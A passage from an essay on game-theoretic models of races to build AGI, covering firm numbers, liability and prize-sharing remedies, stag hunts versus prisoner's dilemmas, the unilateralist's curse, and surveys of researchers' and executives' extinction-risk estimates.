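A small race invented for illustration reproduces both effects. All firms have the same resources. The first to reach AGI gets a prize of 1 if the system is safe, and every firm loses 1 if there is a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe equals the share of resources that the winner put into speed, and firms discount the future at 5 percent a year. A firm that put everything into speed would take 20 years on average to reach AGI if resources were scarce, and two years if they were ample.

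| Firms | Risk, scarce resources | Risk, ample resources | Average value of AGI's arrival to each firm, ample resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% | +0.18 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 6 | 27% | 29% | −0.17 |

In this example, firms lose on average from AGI's arrival when more than three of them race. With six firms, the average loss is 0.17 each, but a firm that dropped out would lose 0.28 on average. The other five would still race, with a 28 percent risk of catastrophe, and the firm that dropped out would share the catastrophe without any chance of the prize.

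The effect of extra resources changes sign because of discounting. When AGI's arrival is good for a firm on average, the firm wants it soon. Ample resources bring it soon anyway, so the firm gains less by hurrying and spends more on safety. When AGI's arrival is bad for the firm on average, the firm wants to delay it. Ample resources make delay harder, so the firm gains less by holding back and spends more on speed.

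In this illustration, the critical number is 2 plus the ratio of the prize to the loss. For the firm in the earlier example, which could gain $5 trillion and lose $1 trillion, it would be seven. An industry below the critical number is not necessarily safe, since with seven such firms the chance of catastrophe would be 42 percent. Limited liability therefore makes it easier for a race to be profitable for the firms but far too dangerous for everyone else.

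The remedies also depend on the number of firms. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's suggestion that governments limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress. By the same reasoning, a tax on computing power could make a race between a few firms more dangerous. The researchers also see value in a public AI project that puts safety first, and in firms that can credibly commit to going slowly, because their rivals should then slow down too.

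Having fewer competitors does not reduce risk in every model. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes that every player uses its own system and that the chance of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless player. Any stricter player can then loosen its restrictions to match without adding danger, so all players end up equally reckless. The player that values winning most determines how reckless they all are.

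In his model, a race between two players can be the most dangerous. With five players instead of two, the incentive to loosen restrictions is about a third weaker if the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, but about 28 percent stronger if the gain is ten times the loss.

The two models differ in whose system can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, only the winner's can, so a team in a crowded field will probably never suffer from its own carelessness. In Polborn's race, a player that becomes the most reckless endangers everyone, including itself, whether or not it wins, and it gains less by doing so in a crowded field. Mergers are therefore a better remedy for a race to one decisive system than for an industry with many dangerous systems.

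### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

Tan takes two rivals who are close to finishing and asks when one of them will deploy. Deployment costs I, and the system is worth V if it works. With probability δ it causes a catastrophe that costs each rival D. (Tan writes π for the probability that the system works, so his 1 − π is δ here.) If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

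deploying first: (1−δ)·V − δ·D − I

coming second: −δ·D

Both payoffs include the expected cost of the catastrophe, because a rival that waits is not protected if the other's system fails. That cost cancels out when a rival compares the two payoffs, so each rival prefers to deploy whenever (1−δ)·V is greater than I. With I = 1 and δ = 0.1, each prefers to deploy if V is above about 1.11.

| Decider | Deploys when V exceeds | D = 10 | D = 100 |
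|---|---|---|---|
| A rival in the race | I/(1−δ) | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| A single player with no rival | (I + δD)/(1−δ) | 2.22 | 12.2 |
| The planner | (I + 2δD)/(1−δ) | 3.33 | 23.3 |

The planner waits longest because it counts the losses of both rivals. Tan calls the range between the rival's threshold and the single player's threshold the "suicide region" because a rival deploys there even though it expects to lose by doing so. At V = 2, a rival loses 0.2 on average if it deploys and 1 if it comes second.

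Tan expects that even a serious accident would not slow the race by itself, because it would only convince the rivals that D is larger.

A larger D can even speed up the race if each rival thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a rival puts the risk at 10 percent for its own system and 15 percent for the other's. Deploying first would then lower its risk of losing D by 5 percentage points, and its threshold would fall from 1.11 to 0.56. If D were 100, it would deploy even a worthless system to keep the other from going first.

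One remedy Tan proposes is a liability that falls only on the rival that deploys. The catastrophe then affects the decision again, because its cost no longer appears in both payoffs. A liability of D would raise the rivals' threshold to the single player's 2.22, and a liability of 2D would raise it to the planner's 3.33. Nobody could collect the liability after an extinction, so Tan wants the developer to post the money in advance and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate.

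He admits that a deposit of 2D is impossible in practice when D is the cost of global ruin, and considers the rule most useful for disasters that people survive. However, his formula assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if the system fails, which happens with probability δ. Under the rule he describes, a developer without a certificate would always lose it. In the example, a certain loss of 2 would deter a rival as much as a 10 percent chance of losing 20, so the deposit could be a tenth of the size. That would still be enormous if D were the cost of extinction.

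The other remedy is to share the prize. If the second rival receives a share S of the system's value, the race slows to the planner's pace when

S = δD/(I + 2δD)

This gives a share of one third when D is 10 and 48 percent when D is 100. The share never needs to exceed half, because nobody gains by being first when the split is equal.

Sharing the prize also lowers risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If two teams know nothing about their capabilities, μ = 1, and each is hostile only because the loser gets nothing, the risk of disaster is 50 percent. It would fall to 25 percent if the winner had to give the loser a quarter of the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a similar race with a windfall clause, a promise by firms to share extreme profits.

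Prize-sharing can be hard to enforce. In Tan's model, the winner gains complete dominance over the loser, and a winner with that much power could refuse to share. A windfall clause is more credible between companies in one country, where a court can enforce it, than between rival states.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who defend racing often say that AI companies, or the United States and China, are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Tan's result is even bleaker, because the rivals in his model race at a loss however large the catastrophe is.

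Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that the race is not always a prisoner's dilemma, despite the title of their paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They model two countries that each choose once between a baseline pace and a faster pace with less care for safety. If the benefit of being first is larger than the expected harm from the added risk, both countries accelerate. If the expected harm is larger, both may still accelerate, but mutual restraint is also stable because neither country gains by accelerating alone.

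The two results differ on what happens when one side holds back. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and he assumes the other side will deploy, so a side that waits avoids none of the risk. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries choose before the race starts, and if both hold back, whichever country builds AGI builds a safer version.

Tan's numbers give a similar result if both rivals can wait. The illustration below uses his payoffs with D = 10 and δ = 0.1. If both rivals try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. If both wait, each gets zero.

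| Value of the system | Deploying alone | Waiting while the other deploys | Both try to deploy | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.1 | −1 | −1.05 | Neither wants to deploy |
| 2 | −0.2 | −1 | −0.6 | Stag hunt |
| 3 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 1.6 | −1 | 0.3 | Both gain by racing |

In Tan's suicide region, the rivals play a stag hunt, in which each prefers to wait if the other waits and to race if the other races, so they could avoid racing if each trusted the other to hold back. Between the single player's threshold of 2.22 and the planner's of 3.33, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone is not enough to prevent a race.

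Cooperation in the stag hunt also gets harder as the system becomes more valuable. At V = 1.5, a rival should wait if it thinks the other is at least 21 percent likely to wait. That threshold rises to 67 percent at V = 2 and 96 percent at V = 2.2. An agreement that holds while AGI is far off could therefore fail when AGI is near, unless the rivals can check on each other much better by then.

An essay on LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, expresses the same point as a probability threshold. The race changes from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt when the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from doom. The cutoff is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

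This cutoff is the same as the risk threshold G/(G + L), so the type of game depends on who is deciding. The profit-maximising firm in the earlier illustration has a threshold of 83 percent, and two such firms would be in a prisoner's dilemma at almost any plausible risk. The rich founder with γ = 2, who counts only consumption and would accept a 0.14 percent risk of death, would be in a stag hunt at almost any risk worth discussing. The prospect of a longer life would raise the founder's cutoff.

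Other writers on races between states also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race a "trust dilemma", because the assumptions that would justify racing also imply a high risk of war or loss of control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root finds that adding the accumulated danger to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

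None of these arguments shows that developers will cooperate. In a stag hunt, racing out of distrust is as stable an outcome as cooperating.

### When rivals can watch each other

Real developers can speed up, slow down and respond to one another for years, rather than choosing once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each set their own pace at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a firm's top speed of 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level safety research has reached. If it goes above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

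A firm's profit rises with its own progress at a rate α and falls with its rival's progress at a rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous it is for progress to outpace safety.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Racing only |
| In between | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1−g)α | Keeping pace with safety |

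In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would earn more if both kept pace with safety. But if its rival never slows down, the leader races, because it earns 0.3448 per unit of its present profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down.

More danger therefore helps cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it makes no difference in Tan's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends on the more advanced firm, so a firm gains something by slowing down: when the leader pauses, the danger stops growing until the follower catches up. Low danger is more worrying, because firms that see little danger race indefinitely, even though it grows as they move further ahead of safety. If firms start too far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing even when the danger is high.

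Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour restraint. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can develop a stronger system internally before its rival finds out can build a larger lead by cheating. In the middle range of hazards, the firms can then limit development to the pace of safety research only if the delay before discovery is short enough.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous. Their teams choose a safety level once and cannot react, so they use information only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival that breaks the truce, and the fear of that response deters both from breaking it. Transparency is therefore useful mainly when developers have a truce to protect. Tan adds that monitoring would calm the early part of a race but could set off a sprint at the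 end, when a lagging rival learns that it is about to lose.

### Pausing only with a lead

Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy is a real example of a developer's caution depending on its rivals. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

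The new rule resembles the leader's choice in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team takes as much care over safety as its lead allows. It likewise fails in a close race, when Armstrong's model predicts the most danger, because nobody would pause if every developer followed it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evenly matched firms can pause together if the hazard is high enough and their progress is not too far ahead of safety.

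Anthropic's reason for the change is easier to defend if a pause by one company achieves little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during the period in which AI takes over AI research and becomes better than the best human scientists. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months. A common rule that sets the same research effort for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

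Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one firm's restraint, but only if rivals believe its promise to hold back. Anthropic's original pledge was such a promise, but the company was free to rewrite it, which shows that these promises do little to bind the firms that make them.

Gan's numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Even the common rule leaves out losses to people outside the labs. His main contribution is to separate two reasons for racing: the externality, in which each of three labs counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and the contest for commercial leadership.

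Under Gan's assumptions, impatience and the externality together justify only about a tenth of the safety that a racing lab gives up for each month it saves, and he attributes the rest to the contest. Averaged over the order in which the two are removed, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk from racing if the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and for 44 percent if it is 25 percent. But Gan does not measure the strength of the contest. He sets it so that the labs choose the speed he assumed, so whatever the other reasons don't explain is attributed to the contest.

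In Gan's model, the contest would disappear if all labs published their research findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance every lab, so each would bear all the danger it added. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real open-source releases come late, leave out some research and help foreign rivals.

In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much by going faster. Even requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the baseline in his model, would lower the risk only from 75 percent to about 54 percent.

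## Why the most optimistic developer decides: the unilateralist's curse

In the race models, competition creates much of the gap between developers and the planner, but a gap would remain even if every developer cared only about the common good. Developers would still have to estimate how dangerous a system is, and some would get it wrong. If any one of them can release the system alone, the most optimistic developer decides whether it is released.

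Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but they multiplied, became the country's most hated pest and destroyed large areas of farmland.

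### The highest of several estimates

Bostrom and colleagues imagine N parties who all want to take an action if its true value V is positive and to leave it alone if V is negative. Each estimates V with a random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. When V is negative, a party correctly holds back with probability F(−V), and all N parties hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

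P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. A single party then has a 16 percent chance of acting wrongly. The chance that at least one party does so is 58 percent with five parties and 82 percent with ten.

The opposite mistake, failing to take a beneficial action, is much rarer. If V were +1, it would happen only if all five parties underestimated V badly enough to hold back, a chance of about 1 in 10,000.

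Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the right to drill in the same oil field, each makes its own estimate of how much oil is there, and the company with the highest estimate usually wins. The more companies bid, the more likely the winner is to have overestimated the amount of oil and paid too much.

### A gap between people who agree

The same arithmetic applies to estimates of extinction risk. Suppose every developer uses the planner's threshold, say Jones's 7.1 percent for infinite consumption with γ = 2. Suppose also that a typical error (one standard deviation) makes the odds of extinction look 2.3 times too high or too low. If the true risk is 15 percent, each developer has a 16 percent chance of judging the risk acceptable, and the chance that at least one of five does is again 58 percent.

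A single decision-maker who made errors of this size would have an even chance of deploying a system with a true risk of 7.1 percent. With three developers, there is an even chance that at least one deploys a system with a true risk of 13 percent. That risk rises to 16 percent with five developers and 21 percent with ten. Five developers who share the planner's goals and threshold therefore behave, as a group, like one developer whose threshold is more than twice as high.

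### When developers make the same mistakes

These figures are for parties whose errors are independent. But developers who read the same research and run similar tests will probably make some of the same mistakes. The illustrative figures below show how often at least one party acts when V is −1 and part of the variance in the errors is common to all parties.

| Parties | No shared error | Half shared | 90% shared |
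|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 32% | 23% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 30% |

If the parties all made the same errors, the chance would stay at 16 percent however many parties there were. But they could then learn nothing from each other's judgement, so their mistakes would be harder to catch.

### Reasoning like a careful bidder

A bidder can avoid the winner's curse by asking what the oil field is probably worth if every other company thinks it is worth less, and bidding no more than that. Bostrom and colleagues recommend the same reasoning to anyone who could act alone. A decision to act changes the outcome only if everyone else holds back, in which case the others probably have lower estimates of the action's value.

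They calculate how much higher each party should set its bar for acting when the parties can't communicate. In their example, actions are as likely to be good as bad, and the true values vary as much as the errors in the parties' estimates. A party that is the only one able to act should do so whenever its estimate is above zero. If two parties can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, each should require at least 1.

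By the same formula, each of five parties should act only if it estimates the action's value at about 1.13 or more. They would then take the action worth −1 only 8 percent of the time, instead of 58 percent, and would still take an action worth +1 about 95 percent of the time. If four parties used this threshold and the fifth acted on any positive estimate, the chance of taking the bad action would rise from 8 to 21 percent.

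People often fail to reason this way. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses experiments in which a buyer bids for a company whose value only the seller knows. The seller accepts only bids at or above that value, so acceptance implies that the company is worth no more than the buyer offered. In one version, a buyer who allowed for this would bid 3.00, and a buyer who ignored it would bid 3.56. The actual buyers bid more than 3.56. In a related experiment, overbidding largely disappeared when researchers presented the problem as a choice between lotteries, so that buyers no longer had to work out what winning would imply.

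The evidence on whether professionals avoid the winner's curse is mixed. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) cites studies that found it in sales of mineral rights, book publishing and baseball's market for players. But *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, cites a study of federal auctions in which firms bid quite rationally. Firms that bid regularly can learn from their losses, which AI developers could not do after an extinction.

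The essay also argues that altruists who think carefully would not simply follow their own estimates. It uses an example from Bostrom and colleagues in which scientists have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and any of them could publish the discovery. A scientist who favours publishing should reason that, if nobody else publishes, the others must all think it harmful, and should therefore stay silent. But if every scientist reasons this way, their silence no longer reveals what they think, so each should trust their own judgement again. The solution is for scientists who favour publishing to do so only with some probability.

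Suppose there are 15 scientists, each of whom judges correctly 75 percent of the time, and wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly withholding. Each scientist who favours publication should publish with a probability of about 15 percent. The illustrative figures below compare this rule with others.

| Rule | Harmful paper appears | Useful paper never appears |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows their own judgement | 99% | Almost never |
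| Everyone randomises | 43% | 18% |
| One scientist decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Careful reasoning more than halves the risk of a harmful paper, but the group would make fewer mistakes overall if it let one scientist decide. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that if identical parties can't communicate and all follow the best strategy they could share, none of them can improve the outcome by deviating alone. He adds that they could plausibly do better if someone could assign them different roles.

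### Sharing, voting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They also suggest that the parties share information, so that they reach similar estimates, or defer to a group decision while keeping their own opinions.

The illustrative figures below show how often five parties would wrongly take the action worth −1 under different rules.

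| Rule | No shared error | Half shared |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 41% |
| One party decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 11% |
| All act on their average estimate | 1% | 10% |

Voting and averaging work best when developers' errors are independent, which is also when the curse is strongest, but neither can remove an error that all developers share.

Sharing information is the most effective rule in the table, but the parties may not know who else could act, and they may still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, as with the HIV discovery.

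Deference can work through existing laws or new agreements. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for restarting the work. National laws are less useful when several countries could act, because the most optimistic country will probably allow the action.

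It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting the vote to parties capable of acting excludes everyone who decided early on that the project was a bad idea and never developed the ability to carry it out. A vote among AI developers would exclude these people and everyone else who would bear the risk. Including them would bring the vote closer to the planner's view, though outsiders may know less about the systems.

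### When one party can block everyone else

When an action needs everybody's consent, the curse works in reverse and the most pessimistic party decides. If an action is worth +1 and each of five parties can veto it, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one wrongly blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members can each veto a resolution, although they accept that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than mistaken estimates.

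*The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) applies the curse to censorship. A writer who publishes something harmful against everyone else's advice is acting unilaterally, but so is a reviewer who blocks a harmless article that all the other reviewers would allow. Likewise, requiring all of several regulators to approve a new AI system would replace a bias towards release with a bias against it, while a majority rule would avoid both biases.

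A pause in AI development also needs every developer's cooperation, because any one of them can break it. If the pause would be beneficial, the developer that values it least decides whether it lasts.

### How well the model fits AI developers

Only a small number of firms now build the most advanced AI systems, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). With three independent developers, the chance of a mistake in the example is 40 percent, compared with 82 percent for ten. But the number of developers could grow. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to the leading models with far more efficient training, showed that the cost of entry can be overcome, and that others may copy, steal or rediscover AI capabilities. A system that every developer holds back this year could therefore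 still be released later, once more developers can build it.

Developers probably make some of the same errors because they use similar methods, but their errors are unlikely to be identical. Altman's estimate of 2 percent and Amodei's of 25 percent are far apart, even allowing for the broader range of bad outcomes Amodei was describing. Differences this large could make the curse substantial.

Bostrom and colleagues model a single decision, but developers release new systems several times a year. If five developers faced three decisions like the one in the example, with new independent errors each time, the chance of at least one harmful release would be 93 percent. That figure is probably too high, because a developer who is too optimistic about one system is likely to be too optimistic about the next, so the mistakes would tend to come from the same developer.

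Repeated decisions also let developers learn from smaller accidents. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Bostrom and colleagues find that the curse is milder when people can undo the action, but undoing it still takes resources, and some of the harm may come before anyone notices.

The model's least realistic assumption is that developers disagree only about the facts, since real developers also have commercial reasons to go ahead. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut back its use of Anthropic's models, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. One willing supplier was enough, as the model predicts.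 But OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, so the episode may have had more to do with business or the contract's terms than with different estimates of the danger.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes developers who increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary but cannot risk slowing down alone. To the extent that this is true, the curse adds to the pressure of a race, and sharing information would not be enough to stop the developers because it would remove only the risk that comes from mistaken estimates.

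Tan uses "unilateralist's curse" more loosely, for developers who race because each believes that only it would handle AGI safely. He cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, by contrast, an action has the same value whoever takes it. Tan's developers overrate themselves relative to their rivals, and correcting their estimates of the overall danger would not remove this bias.

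This difference matters for the common argument that somebody else will build the system anyway. If all developers were equally safe and cared only about the common good, the argument would give none of them a reason to build, since their own decision would change nothing. Their decision would matter only if everybody else held back, and that restraint would be evidence against building the system. The argument therefore works only for a developer that is actually safer than its rivals or wants the private rewards of being first.

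### Objections to the principle of conformity

The main objection to the principle comes from history. In the 2013 version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun. The 2016 version discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't.

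*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, adds other examples, including Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, through punishment, loyalty and lost funding, so a general principle of conformity would mostly slow progress. It recommends arguing about the specific harms of an action instead.

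Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset excessive respect for authority, which has since weakened, at least in science. In Ellsberg's case, they suggest counting the views of outsiders, many of whom might have voted for the leak.

One comment on the essay argues that the parties in the Galileo and Ellsberg cases were not all pursuing the same common good. The Church had its own values, and most of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in the conduct that the papers revealed. If so, these cases fall outside the model and are weak evidence against it. Past unilateral actions are also weak evidence about extinction, because the damage they did, including that from Austin's rabbits, was survivable, and no historical record could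 include an action that killed everyone.

The 2013 paper also discusses the objection that conformity helps groups that are already powerful. A criminal cartel, for example, is less harmful if each boss is ready to leave it without consulting the others. An agreement among leading AI developers to decide together could also help them keep out competitors or raise prices. Letting outsiders vote would reduce this danger.

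Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but doubts that it matters in most areas, because institutions already limit the damage. A chemist who finds a malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for further testing, since later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Markets likewise benefit from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people expect to fail.

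Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups. These criteria are a better guide than a general principle of conformity. Under them, individual companies would still decide on most releases of ordinary software, and developers would defer to others only when a mistake could be catastrophic and nobody could catch it later.

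## Whether optimists are selected into frontier AI development

The unilateralist's curse arises because several parties can each act alone, so it would be a problem even if AI developers were a random sample of AI researchers. But people choose where to work, and if those who think AI is very dangerous avoid the companies that build it, the people inside those companies will rate the danger lower than the rest of the field does.

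Suppose researchers' estimates of the extinction risk are spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent, and only those with an estimate below 8 percent join a developer. The average estimate is 10 percent in the whole field, 4 percent among those who join and 14 percent among those who stay out. Voting and averaging among those who join, which work well against the curse, would fail here. If the true risk were 10 percent and the planner's threshold were 8 percent, every joiner would still vote to go ahead.

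### How rational people come to overrate their own plans

Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, explains how people can be overoptimistic about their own choices without being irrational. In his model, people start with different beliefs about which actions will succeed, and each person picks the action that seems most likely to work. Everyone overrates some actions and underrates others, but people tend to pick the ones they overrate, so on average they are too optimistic about the actions they choose.

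For example, suppose a person is choosing among ventures that each have a 50 percent chance of success, and the person's estimate for each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 60 percent. The person picks the venture with the highest estimate, which will average 55 percent if there are three ventures and about 58 percent if there are ten. In *Skill or Luck?*, an earlier working paper, Van den Steen uses the same mechanism to conclude that each member of a group may think he or she is the best.

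The effect grows with uncertainty. Daniel Feiler, a business professor, and his co-authors found that people who are less sure what their options are worth are more likely to overestimate the one they choose, according to The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler* (2017). In the illustration, if the field's estimates ran only from 5 to 15 percent, the estimates of those who joined would average 6.5 percent instead of 4. The real spread is much wider. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave estimates from 0 to 100 percent.

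However, a person deciding whether to join a developer must also estimate the gain. In the earlier example with a loss of 100, raising the expected gain from 25 to 50 raises the risk threshold from 20 to 33 percent. Selection can therefore favour people who expect large gains from AI, and these people may also see more danger in it.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives some evidence that experts expect more risk if AI progresses faster. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people by 2100. The median answer was 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Company leaders expect rapid progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts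 fall far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Leaders are therefore more optimistic than the panel about AI's capabilities, but not necessarily about its safety.

### What researchers and developers say

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. The mean estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 18.3 percent. The median was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023.

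Only about a tenth of the researchers invited replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply, which would make the field look more worried than it is. People at the leading companies are probably under-represented because they now publish less at these venues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the previous round framed the question, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. The framing would matter less in a comparison of company staff and academics who answered the same question, because it would push both groups' answers in the same direction.

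The record of statements by people at the companies is much patchier. The table puts the surveys next to statements collected in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), along with Altman's figure from earlier.

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
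|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 survey | Extinction or similar loss of power | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Panel of AI experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people killed by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Extinction | About 2% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Doom", loosely defined | 10–30% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
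| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | About 50% |

Only Altman's estimate is clearly below the researchers' median. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different outcomes, and the definition of an outcome can change its estimated probability a lot. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but they counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic.

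These figures do undermine the idea that the companies go ahead because they are optimistic about the danger. With γ = 2, Jones's planner would accept a risk of at most 7.1 percent for infinite wealth. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent or more and goes ahead anyway must have a higher threshold, perhaps because they expect AI to lengthen lives, or must think that stopping would achieve little because others would continue.

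The stated numbers may not reflect what people believe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Others suspect instead that talk of doom is marketing.

### Worried people who join anyway

Several founders were worried from the start. *An International Agreement* quotes Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees later started Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose. Staff have raised concerns too, with more than 1,100 signing a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The signers are more than a few dissidents, but we can't tell from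 their signatures how likely they think a catastrophe is, and colleagues who didn't sign may have disagreed or feared for their jobs.

Researchers who join because they are worried about the risk can offset much of the selection of optimists. In the opening illustration, if half of the researchers who put the risk above 16 percent also join, hoping to reduce it, the joiners' average estimate rises from 4 to 6.8 percent. If all of them join, the average rises to 8.7 percent, still below the field's average of 10 percent.

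Selection may then depend on a different belief, about how much good one's own work does. The Czech technology site SMARTmania's article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Palisade admits that the sample is not representative, because it found people through its own contacts and members of safety teams are over-represented.

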